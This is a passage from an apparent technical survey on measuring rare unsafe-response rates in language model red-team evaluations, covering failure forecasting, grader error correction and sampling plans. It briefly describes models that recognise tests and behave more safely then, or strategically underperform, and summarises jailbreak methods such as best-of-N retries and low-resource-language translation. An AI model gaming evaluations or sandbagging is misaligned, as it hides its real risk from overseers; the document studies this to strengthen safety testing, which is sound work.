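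*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely a model is to fail on the worst prompt in a much larger set than anyone has tested. It uses *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. The forecast has five steps.

1. Measure the failure probability pᵢ of each of m test prompts.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψᵢ = −ln(−ln pᵢ). The score rises with the probability and spreads out very small values, so that 0.01% becomes −2.22 and 0.1% becomes −1.93.
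3. Take the ten highest scores and record the share of prompts that score at least as high. For the highest of 1,000 prompts this share, S, is about 1/1,000, and for the tenth highest it is about 10/1,000.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to those ten points. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of the scores approaches one of three standard shapes, and for one of them, the *Gumbel distribution*, this line is approximately straight.
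5. For n prompts, find the score that only one prompt in n should exceed, by setting S = 1/n, and convert it back to a probability.

The last step gives:

ψ = −(ln n + b) / a

forecast probability = exp(−exp(−ψ))

Suppose the line from a test of 1,000 prompts passes through 0.01% at one prompt in 100 and 0.1% at one in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then adds 0.288 to the score.

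| Number of prompts | Score | Forecast failure probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.64 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | −1.36 | 2.1% |

The forecast is sensitive to the slope of the line. The forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 0.6% if the line passed through 0.05% at one prompt in 1,000, and 5.9% if it passed through 0.2%. Since the fit uses only ten prompts, a few unusual ones can change the slope.

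The same line also gives a forecast of the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds a chosen threshold, and of the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n prompts once. That chance can be high even if no single prompt is very risky.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts requesting dangerous information about each of 19 chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they fitted the line to 100, 500 or 1,000 of the prompts and forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

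The forecasts of the worst prompt's failure probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 34% of the forecasts were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, underestimated the risk 72% of the time. When the test had 900 prompts and the larger set had 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

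The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, though, and the average absolute errors were below two percentage points.

In most of these tests, "failure" meant that the model produced one particular harmful sentence. Jones and colleagues could calculate the probability of that sentence from the model's token probabilities, without sampling. A model can give the same information in many other ways, so this probability could be far below the real risk.

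They also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 responses per prompt, or 500 where failures were scarce, and looking for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In three cases out of four, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's failure rate would exceed 50%. But a hundred responses can't measure a probability much below 1%, and the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high.

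Every forecast assumes that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues ensured this by drawing both from the same pool, but attackers change their prompts when a request fails. The method also assumes that the line stays straight beyond the tested range. Their experiments extrapolated by up to three orders of magnitude, but going from a test of 1,000 prompts to a deployment with a billion would require extrapolating by six.

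Importance sampling could supply better failure probabilities for the fit. Angell and colleagues tried part of this idea. They estimated the risk of 7,725 rewordings and used 30% of them to predict the chance that the worst of the rest would exceed various thresholds. The predictions were close, but the researchers made them directly from the measured distribution and didn't extend a line beyond it. If the split was random across rewordings, as their description suggests, rewordings of nearly every original request appeared in both groups.

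*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) extends the forecasting method beyond language models. It divides an agent's training tasks into a small set for fitting and a large set that represents deployment, then trains the agent so that the small set gives a better forecast. No published work appears to test the extrapolation itself on a language model newer than Claude 3.5.

### Forecasting repeated attempts

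Attackers can also try the same request many times. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of harmful requests for which at least one of N attempts will succeed. It assumes that each request has a fixed success probability, that attempts are independent, and that the probabilities follow a beta distribution across requests.

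Evaluators make n attempts at each request and fit the beta distribution's two parameters, α and β, to the numbers of successes. For large N, the share of requests that resist every attempt falls in proportion to N raised to the power −α. Starting from the share A(n) that succeeded within n attempts, the forecast is:

A(N) = 1 − [1 − A(n)] × (n/N)^α

If 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.3, or 80%. A smaller α means more requests have success probabilities close to zero, so extra attempts help the attacker less.

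A beta distribution doesn't allow any request to be completely safe, so the forecast always approaches 100% as attempts increase. In the running example, the true share stays at 5% after about 25 attempts per prompt, because only the fragile prompts can fail. Fitting the beta distribution to the results of those 25 attempts gives an α of about 0.018 and a forecast of roughly 15% after 10,000 attempts. A different set of prompts could fit the first 25 attempts just as well and reach 15%, so choosing between 5% and 15% depends on the assumed distribution.

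### Checking an estimate where failures are common enough to count

The estimates answer different questions, so they can all be right and still differ by orders of magnitude.

| Method | What it estimates | How it can fail unnoticed | Check against plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling from a less safe model | Failure probability of a given prompt | The substitute rarely or never gives some of the original model's unsafe responses | Compare the estimates on prompts that fail about once in 1,000 responses |
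| Learned sampling of inputs | Average failure rate over a defined set of inputs | The learning rounds miss a group of failing inputs | Compare the overall rate with a large uniform sample |
| Extrapolation from the riskiest prompts | Failure probability of the worst of n prompts | The line bends beyond the test, or later prompts come from a different distribution | Fit the line to a small part of a large test and forecast the rest |

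Even when the failure rate is one in 1,000, plain sampling takes at least 15,000 trials for a rough estimate, but an evaluator may need to do it only once to check a method that many later tests will use. The check should repeat the method's estimate, which takes fewer trials, many times with fresh samples. If importance sampling gives a good answer in most runs and a very high one in a few, some failures probably have large weights, and the estimate from a single run would usually be too low.

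A test of an estimation method should also include prompts on which plain sampling found no failures, because leaving them out hides overestimates. Errors are easiest to interpret as ratios, since an error of 0.01 percentage points is trivial when the true rate is 1% but is ten times the true rate when that rate is one in 100,000. Yang and colleagues therefore report on a logarithmic scale how far 95% of repeated estimates stray from the truth. Zero has no logarithm, so evaluators need to decide beforehand how to count estimates of zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes a scoring rule for rare-event estimates because underestimates can conceal real failures and overestimates can cause false alarms.

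The two methods may agree at a failure rate of one in 1,000 and still disagree at one in 100,000, because the rarest failures may arise in different ways. Evaluators can check for this by comparing the methods at one in 100, one in 1,000 and, if they can run enough trials, one in 10,000. If the estimate that needs fewer trials falls further below the plain one at each step, it will probably be even further off at one in 100,000.

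## Which errors do not shrink with more trials?

More trials reduce only sampling error. A larger evaluation gives a narrower interval around the wrong failure rate if the grader makes mistakes, the prompts are unlike those users send, or the model behaves differently when tested.

### How false alarms swamp rare failures

A grader can miss an unsafe response or flag a safe one. Its *sensitivity*, Se, is the share of truly unsafe responses that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of truly safe responses that it passes. One minus the specificity is the *false-alarm rate*, f. If the true failure rate is p, the grader reports:

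measured rate = Se × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose 0.1% of a model's responses are unsafe, and the grader catches 90% of unsafe responses but wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. In 100,000 responses, the grader flags 90 of the 100 unsafe ones and 999 of the 99,900 safe ones, so the measured rate is 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate. With a million independent responses, the 95% interval would run from 1.07% to 1.11%, still well above the true rate.

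If a grader wrongly marks 1% of safe responses as failures, a model that never fails will still have a measured failure rate of about 1%. Halving the true failure rate lowers the measured rate only from 1.09% to 1.04%, and detecting that change takes about 660,000 trials per version, compared with 37,000 with a flawless grader.

Grading error grows with repeated attempts when one flagged response is enough to count a request as failed. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sampled 100 responses from Llama 2 7B to each of 50 harmful requests. A keyword check, which flags any response without a stock refusal phrase, flagged at least one response to every request. A grader built on the model Qwen3 flagged at least one for 50% of requests, and an informal manual review did so for about 42%.

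### What agreement figures leave out

Evaluators usually defend an automated grader by reporting how often it agrees with a human. Some of that agreement is due to chance. *Cohen's kappa* compares the observed agreement, A, with the agreement C that would result if both graders flagged the same number of responses as before but chose them at random:

kappa = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In Broadwater and Broadwater's check on 200 responses, the agreement expected by chance was 50%, so the observed agreement of 80.0% gives a kappa of 0.60. In another of their tests, two automated grading schemes agreed on 98.8% of responses, but kappa was only 0.39 because failures were so rare that chance alone would have produced about 98% agreement.

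Larsen compared two automated graders, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on 35,005 responses. The graders agreed on 89.1% of them, with a kappa of 0.62. The Llama grader labeled 5.6% of responses as full compliance, and the Claude grader labeled 8.3%. That gap is about twenty times the standard error of either figure, if the responses are treated as independent. Without human labels, the comparison can't show which grader was closer to the truth. The Claude grader also gave different labels to 3.6% of pairs of identical responses from Qwen 2.5.

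Graders may also measure different things. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Across three models and 50 requests, its success rate was 96.0% by keyword matching and 2.7% according to the Qwen3 grader. They read 50 of one model's responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

Human labels don't settle every case. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two researchers labelled 240 responses and resolved their disagreements, but 108 were still labelled ambiguous or partial compliance. GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of the other 132. The audit deliberately included many responses on which automated graders disagreed, and the paper warns that its proportions are not estimates of a failure rate.

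That warning also applies to *precision*, the share of flagged responses that are truly unsafe. *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a way to make audio-language models refuse harmful requests, checked its grader on 500 responses. The grader flagged 183 of 186 unsafe responses and 43 of 314 safe ones, so its precision was 81%. But 37% of those 500 responses were unsafe. If the true failure rate were 1% and the grader's error rates stayed the same, its precision would be about 7% and the measured failure rate would be 14.5%.

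### Correcting the measured rate

If evaluators know the grader's error rates, they can solve the equation for p:

p = (measured rate − f) / (Se − f)

This is the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, published in 1978. Subtracting f removes the false alarms, and dividing by Se − f (*Youden's index*, or J) accounts for missed failures. In the example, (1.089% − 1%) / 0.89 gives the true rate of 0.1%.

In practice, evaluators have to estimate Se and f from responses that humans have also graded. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a variance formula that includes this uncertainty. Let m be the measured rate in n automatically graded responses, and suppose humans have confirmed n₀ other responses as safe and n₁ as unsafe. In terms of failures, the formula is:

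variance of p ≈ [m(1 − m)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/n₀ + p² Se(1 − Se)/n₁] / J²

When failures are rare, (1 − p)² is almost 1 and p² is almost zero, so most of the uncertainty in the corrected rate comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate. With 100,000 graded responses, 1,000 hand-checked safe ones and 100 hand-checked unsafe ones, the corrected rate has a standard error of 0.36 percentage points, more than three times the true rate of 0.1%. Automatically grading unlimited further responses would reduce the standard error only to 0.35 points. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot to decide how to divide the hand-checking. In this example, it is best to check about 330 safe responses for every unsafe one.

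A grader's error rates remain uncertain even if it makes no mistakes on the hand-checked responses. If it passes all 1,000 safe responses, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3%, three times the failure rate. Some ways of calculating the interval leave out this uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study outside AI safety, repeatedly draws new error rates from those observed in hand-checked data and applies the correction each time. If the observed false-alarm rate were zero, every draw would also be zero. Lee and colleagues avoid this by adding one correct and one incorrect verdict to each hand-checked group before calculating the interval.

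The table shows how much hand-checking is needed to measure the 0.1% rate to within half its value, at 95% confidence. It assumes that human verdicts are correct. The last row also assumes that evaluators already know the grader's sensitivity.

| Method | Responses checked by hand |
|---|---|
| Estimate the false-alarm rate from safe responses, then apply Rogan-Gladen | About 192,000 |
| Have humans grade a random sample and ignore the automated grader | About 15,400 |
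| Combine that random sample with unlimited automated verdicts | About 14,200 |
| Have humans review every flagged response | About 190 |

Rogan-Gladen therefore requires more than twelve times as much hand-checking as using no automated grader. It becomes worthwhile only when the false-alarm rate is roughly equal to the failure rate or lower. The third row uses *prediction-powered inference*, which starts from the failure rate that human checkers find in a random sample and adjusts it by comparing the grader's verdicts on that sample with its verdicts on the rest. This saves little hand-checking here because most of the grader's flags are false alarms.

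Reviewing the flags takes much less work because reviewers remove each false alarm directly, so evaluators don't have to estimate how common false alarms are. Evaluators would collect about 17,000 responses, of which the grader would flag about 190 and human reviewers would confirm about 15 as unsafe. Dividing the number of confirmed failures by the grader's sensitivity corrects for the failures it missed. This correction is the weak point because the sensitivity must be measured on unsafe responses that resemble the model's own. Randomly checking passed responses is a poor substitute because only about one in 10,000 of them is unsafe. Even if evaluators checked 3,000 and found no failures, the rate of missed failures could still be 0.1%, as high as the rate they are trying to measure.

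Testing the failure rate against a fixed limit runs into the same difficulty. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts a limit on the true rate into a limit on the measured rate, then lowers it to allow for uncertainty about the grader. This keeps the chance of approving an unsafe model at a chosen level. One of the paper's illustrations uses a limit of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 automated ones. With a limit of 0.1% and the grader in the example, even a model that never fails would need about 34,000 hand-checked safe responses to have a 50% chance of passing. In the paper's comparisons, every practical method had less power than a test given the grader's exact error rates.

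### When a grader's error rates change

Lee and colleagues show that evaluators can hand-check equal numbers of safe and unsafe responses and still validly apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to a test where failures are rare, if the grader's errors depend only on whether a response is truly safe. In practice, some safe responses are much easier to grade than others, and a validation set may contain mostly difficult ones.

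In Broadwater and Broadwater's check, the human judged 104 responses safe, and the published precision and recall imply that the grader had flagged 17 of them, or 16%. But in the full 150-response runs, the grader flagged 7.5% of Qwen's responses and 0.63% of Gemma's. Rates that low would be impossible if it wrongly flagged 16% of safe responses. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction with these error rates gives Qwen a failure rate of −15%.

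The 200 responses can't be a random sample of the two runs, because the grader flagged 90 of them and a random sample would have contained about eight flagged responses. The human judged 73 of the 90 flagged responses unsafe, and 23 of the 110 that the grader had passed. If the 200 instead combine a random sample of flagged responses with a random sample of passed ones, Qwen's failure rate would be about 25%, more than three times the reported figure. Without knowing how the responses were selected, we can't use the validation results to correct the rate.

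Attacks can make a grader less accurate too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared safety graders with 6,642 human labels on responses to several kinds of attack, and reports that on average the graders did only slightly better than chance. The humans labelled only responses that another automated grader had flagged, so the set left out most of the easy refusals, and the graders would probably have been right more often on a random sample. More generally, the paper concludes that some attacks select for a grader's false alarms as well as for real failures, because they generate up to 10,000 responses per request and keep the one that the grader rates most harmful.

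Comparisons between models are especially unreliable when researchers measure a grader's error rates on one model and reuse them for another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) reports that one grader's Youden's index on biology questions was 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. A corrected comparison that reused the same error rates for both models ranked the wrong one ahead with high confidence. In Fiedler's simulations, prediction-powered inference was much more reliable because it uses human labels for each model.

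An update that changes how a model phrases its refusals can distort the failure rate a safety test measures. If the new phrasing raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.1%, the measured failure rate rises slightly more than it would if the true failure rate doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%.

### Prompts unlike those that users send

Even a flawless grader measures failures only on the prompts in the test. Suppose a model always fails on one kind of prompt, which makes up 0.01% of the prompts evaluators draw from but 30% of those users send. A test of 520 prompts has a 95% chance of finding no failures, although the model would fail on at least 30% of real requests. Kaur makes the general argument that a clean result bounds the failure rate on the test distribution, but doesn't bound the rate in real use without an assumption linking the two.

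If no kind of prompt is more than w times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most w times the rate on the test distribution. With no failures in 520 trials and w = 20, the upper limit rises from 0.57% on the test distribution to 11% in use. If the test omits a kind of prompt that occurs in use, no value of w is large enough, and this calculation gives no upper limit.

Kaur compared two harm benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur measured similarity in two ways, using word frequencies and embeddings.

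| Average similarity | Word frequencies | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Among benchmark prompts | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Between benchmark prompts and user queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

Benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the user queries. By two other measures, the two benchmarks differed from each other about as much as they differed from the user queries, so combining them doesn't produce a sample of real use.

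Kaur limits this finding to ordinary traffic. Harm benchmarks are meant to resemble attacks, and one could do so while being very unlike everyday questions. Testing whether a benchmark resembles attacks would require a large public collection of real attack prompts, and Kaur knows of none. Similar wording is also only indirect evidence about failure rates. Angell and colleagues reworded harmful requests and found that two prompts can share most of their words and have very different failure rates.

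A model may also learn to refuse the particular wording of public test prompts without becoming safer in general. Kaur therefore recommends reporting results on reworded prompts and on kinds of attack developers haven't seen, and having independent bodies keep some test sets private.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. Kaur cites research showing that models can strategically underperform when they detect an evaluation. The same ability could let a model behave more safely during a test than in use.

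If a model fails on a share p of responses in use, but recognises a share s of the test prompts as tests and never fails on those, its measured failure rate is (1 − s) × p. A model that fails on 1% of responses in use and recognises 90% of test prompts would have a measured rate of 0.1%, and more trials would only make that figure more precise.

Recognition could also affect every trial in an evaluation. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model with a 1% failure rate recognises the evaluation and behaves safely throughout. The probability of a clean result then never falls below 10%, however many trials the evaluators run, so a clean result can multiply the odds that the model never fails, rather than failing 1% of the time, by at most ten. Without recognition, 520 clean trials would multiply those odds by 186. Kaur makes a related argument that if a single strategy determines all of a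 model's behaviour under test, combining many results can't provide more information than that strategy allows.

A *positive control*, one of the standard safeguards, can fail for the same reason. Evaluators first try their procedure on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability and measure how often the procedure elicits it. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a red-team campaign elicits harm from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time. A campaign that elicits nothing therefore multiplies the odds that the target is acceptable by nine. But if an unsafe target, unlike the reference model, recognised half of all campaigns and behaved safely in those, the factor would be only 1.6.

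### Settings and silent updates

A measured rate also applies only to the settings used in the test. Larsen found the lowest rate of full compliance, 3.0%, at the highest temperature tested, and suggests this may be because the responses became less coherent. In Broadwater's calibration runs on Gemma, the failure rate rose with temperature. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a test at one temperature gives a cautious estimate for another.

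The system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the user's message, can matter much more. Broadwater and Broadwater tested Qwen on the 313 StrongREJECT requests, with 25 responses to each. Without a safety instruction in the system prompt, 57 requests drew at least one unsafe response, compared with 6 when the prompt included a short safety instruction.

Developers can also change a model while its name stays the same. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly because companies often update or withdraw them without notice. Open models can also change when another company hosts them. Broadwater and Broadwater used a hosting service and didn't keep identifiers for the exact model revisions or numerical precision. If a later test gave a different failure rate, they could not rule out a change in the hosted model.

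## How should a red-team evaluation be planned when failures are rare and uneven?

Evaluators can use red-teaming to find failures for developers to fix, or to measure how often failures happen. To find failures, they should concentrate on the prompts most likely to cause them. Evaluators who want to measure a rate have to select each prompt with a known probability, and include many prompts that will probably be safe. One budget can cover both jobs if evaluators keep the two sets of results separate.

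### Why prompts chosen for failing cannot give a rate

In the running example, 5% of prompts fail on 20% of responses. If evaluators take one response to each of 1,000 prompts, about ten prompts will fail. If they run those ten prompts many more times, they will find a failure rate of 20%. That figure is right for the ten prompts, but it is twenty times the overall rate of 1%.

Choosing prompts this way also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose an old and a new version both fail on 1% of responses, but on unrelated sets of fragile prompts. On the prompts that made the old version fail, the old version will fail again 20% of the time and the new version 1%. The new version then looks twenty times safer, although both have the same overall failure rate.

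OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares models on a fixed set of jailbreaks that attacking models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. It gives 95% confidence intervals and says to expect lower refusal rates from the earlier models. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. This tests whether Astra can refuse attacks unlike its training examples, but the older models are still at a disadvantage.

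Evaluators can favour risky prompts and still estimate a rate if they know each prompt's probability of selection. The *Horvitz-Thompson estimator* divides each failure by that probability:

estimated rate = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ/πᵢ

N is the number of prompts in the whole set, yᵢ is 1 if tested prompt i failed and 0 if not, and πᵢ is the probability that evaluators would select prompt i. For example, evaluators might sort 1,000 prompts into 100 suspicious ones and 900 ordinary ones, then randomly sample prompts from each group and collect one response to each.

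| Group | Prompts | Tested | Selection probability | Failures | Failures after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 100 | 80 | 0.8 | 16 | 20 |
| Ordinary | 900 | 90 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 170 | – | 17 | 30 |

The raw failure rate is 17 out of 170, or 10%, but the reweighted estimate is 30 out of 1,000, or 3%. The estimate's standard error is about one percentage point, and nearly all of it comes from the ordinary group, where each failure counts as ten.

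Like importance sampling, the method needs every prompt to have some chance of selection, and that chance must be known. A human red-teamer who follows a hunch can't say how likely they were to try each prompt, so the failures they find show what can go wrong but not how often.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* (Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues, 2025) compared seven sampling techniques on DistilBERT, a small language model that labelled text as positive or negative. On one dataset, the model mislabelled 7.75% of the sentences. With 200 tests, random sampling found 16.7 errors on average. A technique that favoured sentences on which the model was unsure found 85.3. Because that is 43% of the tests, well above the model's actual error rate, the results had to be reweighted to estimate that rate.

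Finding more errors did not guarantee a better estimate. One technique found at least 70 errors in every dataset but estimated accuracy worse than most other techniques, while random sampling found between 16 and 23 and gave some of the most accurate estimates. These errors were far more common than most safety failures, and evaluators rarely have anything like a confidence score to predict where a chatbot will fail.

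### Dividing a budget between families

The simplest way to estimate an overall failure rate is to give each family a share of the trials equal to its weight, such as its share of real use. The fraction of all trials that fail then estimates the weighted rate without correction.

If evaluators roughly know the family rates, they can do better with *Neyman allocation*, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. It gives more trials to families whose outcomes vary more:

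trials for family j ∝ wⱼ × √(pⱼ(1 − pⱼ))

Here wⱼ is the family's weight and pⱼ is its failure rate. The table divides 10,000 independent trials among three families whose overall failure rate is 1.27%. The last two columns use rates from a pilot of 100 trials per family, which found ten failures in family C and none in A or B.

| Family | Weight | True rate | Proportional | Neyman, true rates | Neyman, pilot rates | Neyman, adjusted pilot rates |
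|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% | 7,000 | 3,072 | 0 | 5,244 |
| B | 20% | 1% | 2,000 | 2,763 | 0 | 1,498 |
| C | 10% | 10% | 1,000 | 4,165 | 10,000 | 3,258 |
| Standard error (points) | | | 0.108 | 0.072 | – | 0.080 |

Neyman allocation reduces the standard error by a third when it is based on the true rates, but if it were based on the pilot rates, all the remaining trials would go to a family that makes up a tenth of use. This could easily happen, because there is a 33% chance that both A and B show no failures in 100 trials.

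If evaluators then use the pilot's zeros as the rates for A and B, they will report an overall rate of about 1.00% with a standard error of 0.03 points. The resulting confidence interval excludes the true rate of 1.27%, and the evaluators could not tell this from their results. The 100 trials without a failure in family B are compatible with any failure rate up to 3%, which could add up to 0.6 points to the overall rate.

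Economists face this problem in experiments where they use a pilot to decide how many people receive a treatment. Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, shows that the plug-in version of Neyman's rule can lose an unlimited amount of precision in the worst case, because it assigns no further observations to a group whose pilot results are all the same. In simulations based on four field experiments, with pilots of 30 people, the average loss was infinite in six of nine settings. Ignoring the pilot never raised the variance by more than 5.6%.

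Cai and Rafi (2022) prove in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* that when the pilot is small, Neyman allocation can do worse than an even split, however large the main round is. This is a particular risk when outcomes have high kurtosis, meaning that extreme values contribute much of the variance. Rare failures have very high kurtosis. A pass-or-fail outcome with a 1% failure rate has a kurtosis of 98, compared with 3 for a normal distribution.

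One remedy is to add half a failure and half a safe response to each family's pilot count before applying the formula. A family with no failures in 100 trials then has a working rate of about 0.5%. The last column of the table shows that every family then gets a reasonable share of the trials, and the standard error is within 11% of the lowest possible. Yamin's own rule is similar, but uses the midpoint of a confidence interval for each group's standard deviation.

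Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, add a constant of 0.75 to each group's estimated standard deviation and require at least one trial per group. On four question-answering benchmarks, their method needed 22.9% fewer human labels on average for the same precision. A pass-or-fail outcome can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so with this constant one group's sampling rate is never more than 1.7 times another's. For rare failures, the method would allocate trials nearly in proportion to group size.

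A minimum of one trial per family keeps every family in the evaluation but is too few to support a claim about any of them. Evaluators should set the minimum high enough to support the weakest claim they want to make about any family. They need 59 independent trials with no failures to put a family's failure rate below 5%, and 299 to put it below 1%. Yamin objects that a fixed minimum ignores how strong the pilot's evidence is. This is fair when the only goal is a precise average, but safety evaluators usually have to report on each family.

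### Looking again at prompts that passed

Broadwater and Broadwater compared 5 and 150 responses per prompt and found that many prompts that produced no failures in 5 responses produced some in 150. Running every prompt 150 times takes a lot of compute, so they tested whether evaluators could predict which of the prompts with no failures in 5 responses were worth testing further.

1. They ran each of the 5,694 AIRBench prompts five times.
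2. They trained a standard prediction program, which combines many small decision trees, to predict failures from the wording and meaning of the prompt. It scored each prompt using a version that had not seen any prompt with the same intent.
3. They ranked the prompts that had no failures in the five runs, from highest predicted risk to lowest.
4. They used a separate run of 150 responses per prompt to see where the hidden failures were.

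For Qwen, the top tenth of the ranking held 25.4% of the prompts with hidden failures (95% interval: 23.1% to 28.2%). For Gemma, it held 18.7% (95% interval: 13.4% to 23.6%). A random tenth would hold 10%. Of the 493 prompts in Qwen's top tenth, 201 failed in the deeper run.

Much simpler rankings did nearly as well. The table gives the number of hidden failures in the top tenth as a multiple of the number expected by chance.

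| Ranking | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Trained program | 2.54 | 1.87 |
| Average similarity to the five most similar prompts that failed | 2.40 | 1.68 |
| Share of the 20 most similar prompts that failed | 2.31 | 1.82 |
| Longest prompts first | 0.82 | 1.64 |

Evaluators can therefore get most of the benefit by looking near the failures they have already found. The gain is modest. Running the top tenth of Qwen's clean prompts 150 times each takes about 74,000 responses instead of the 738,000 needed for all of them, but it misses three quarters of the hidden failures. The result is also weaker outside AIRBench. On StrongREJECT without a safety instruction, the top tenth held only 3 of 21 hidden failures. Because the program is trained on an automated grader's labels, it may partly be predicting which prompts the grader mislabels.

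Broadwater and Broadwater warn that failure rates among the selected prompts are not population rates and that a low score doesn't show a prompt is safe. Adding a random sample of the lower-ranked prompts would fix the first problem. For Qwen, the lower nine tenths contained 4,430 prompts, of which 589 had hidden failures. Running each of 200 randomly chosen prompts from this group 150 times would find about 27 with hidden failures. Scaling that count up to all 4,430 prompts and adding the 201 from the top tenth would estimate the total of 790 to within about 200, at 95% confidence.

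### Campaigns as trials

A red-teamer who writes each probe in response to the last answer changes the chance of success as the session goes on. *CART*, an automated red-teaming system, does the same. *CART* (2026) describes a 99-round test covering 12 risk categories in which the first 12 rounds produced no failures. The thirteenth showed the first sign of weakness, and the system aimed 58 of the 87 probes after round 12 at the two weakest categories, compared with about 15 under an even split. This is a sensible way to search, but the share of probes that produce failures then depends on where the system aimed them.

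A whole campaign counts as one trial, so ten clean campaigns of 100 probes each are ten clean trials. With 95% confidence, the chance that another campaign of the same kind would succeed is below 26%. Treating the 1,000 probes as independent trials would give a limit of 0.3%.

How much a clean campaign says about the model depends on how the same procedure performs on models whose condition is known. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign succeeds against a model with the fault, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. Kaur shows that n clean campaigns multiply the odds that the model has the fault by:

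[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of faulty models but also against 85% of acceptable ones. Five clean campaigns then multiply the odds that the model is faulty by (0.10/0.15)⁵, or 0.13. With the earlier rates of 90% and 10%, a single clean campaign multiplies those odds by 0.11, so it is stronger evidence than the five together. Since both procedures succeed equally often against faulty models, a high attack success rate alone doesn't make a clean result convincing.

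Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, make a broader case against relying on attack success rates, arguing that many published comparisons of systems or attacks are between unlike quantities or use measurements of low validity.

Evaluators estimate q₁ with a positive control, such as a copy of the model that the developer has trained to have the fault. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their procedures succeed against them. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model that evaluators are confident is acceptable. If they can only put an upper limit on q₀, they can use that limit to get a cautious value for the evidence.

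A few reference campaigns are not enough to estimate reliably how much a clean campaign lowers the odds that a model is faulty. If a procedure succeeds in nine of ten campaigns against the faulty reference model and one of ten against the sound one, the best estimate is that a clean campaign divides those odds by nine. But the 95% intervals run from 55.5% to 99.7% for q₁, the success rate against the faulty model, and from 0.3% to 44.5% for q₀, the rate against the sound one. With q₁ at its lower limit and q₀ at its upper limit, the factor is only 1.25. With 45 successes in 50 campaigns against the faulty model and 5 in 50 against the sound one, the factor at those limits rises to 3.6.

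OpenAI's system card counts a model as successful against an adaptive attack with a budget of n attempts only if the model avoids giving unsafe help in all n. This measure is closer to what a persistent attacker would experience than an average over attempts. Its precision depends mainly on how many separate requests or scenarios the attackers tried.

### A plan for 20,000 responses

Suppose evaluators have a catalogue of several thousand kinds of harmful request. They want to know how often a model gives unsafe help, counting each kind equally, and which prompts produce it. Before starting, they fix the grading rule, the model settings and the sample size.

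The evaluators draw 60 families, or kinds of request, at random from their catalogue. If 5% of the catalogue's families produce failures, 60 is just enough for a 95% chance of including at least one of those. They write 100 prompts for each family and run every prompt twice, which uses 12,000 of their 20,000 responses. The other 8,000 are for the second stage.

To see what the plan would deliver, assume the model is like the running example. In six of the 60 families, half the prompts are fragile, each failing on 20% of responses, and no other prompt ever fails. This makes 300 fragile prompts out of 6,000 and an overall failure rate of 1%. Assume also that a tenth of the whole catalogue resembles these six families.

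On average, the first stage produces 120 failures on 108 different prompts. About 12 prompts fail twice. Fewer than one would be expected to if every prompt had the same 1% risk, so evaluators can see that failures cluster on certain prompts. Running 200 prompts per family once would reduce the standard error for new prompts by only 5% and would require writing twice as many prompts.

The precision of the 1% estimate depends on what it describes.

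| What the rate describes | Standard error (points) | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
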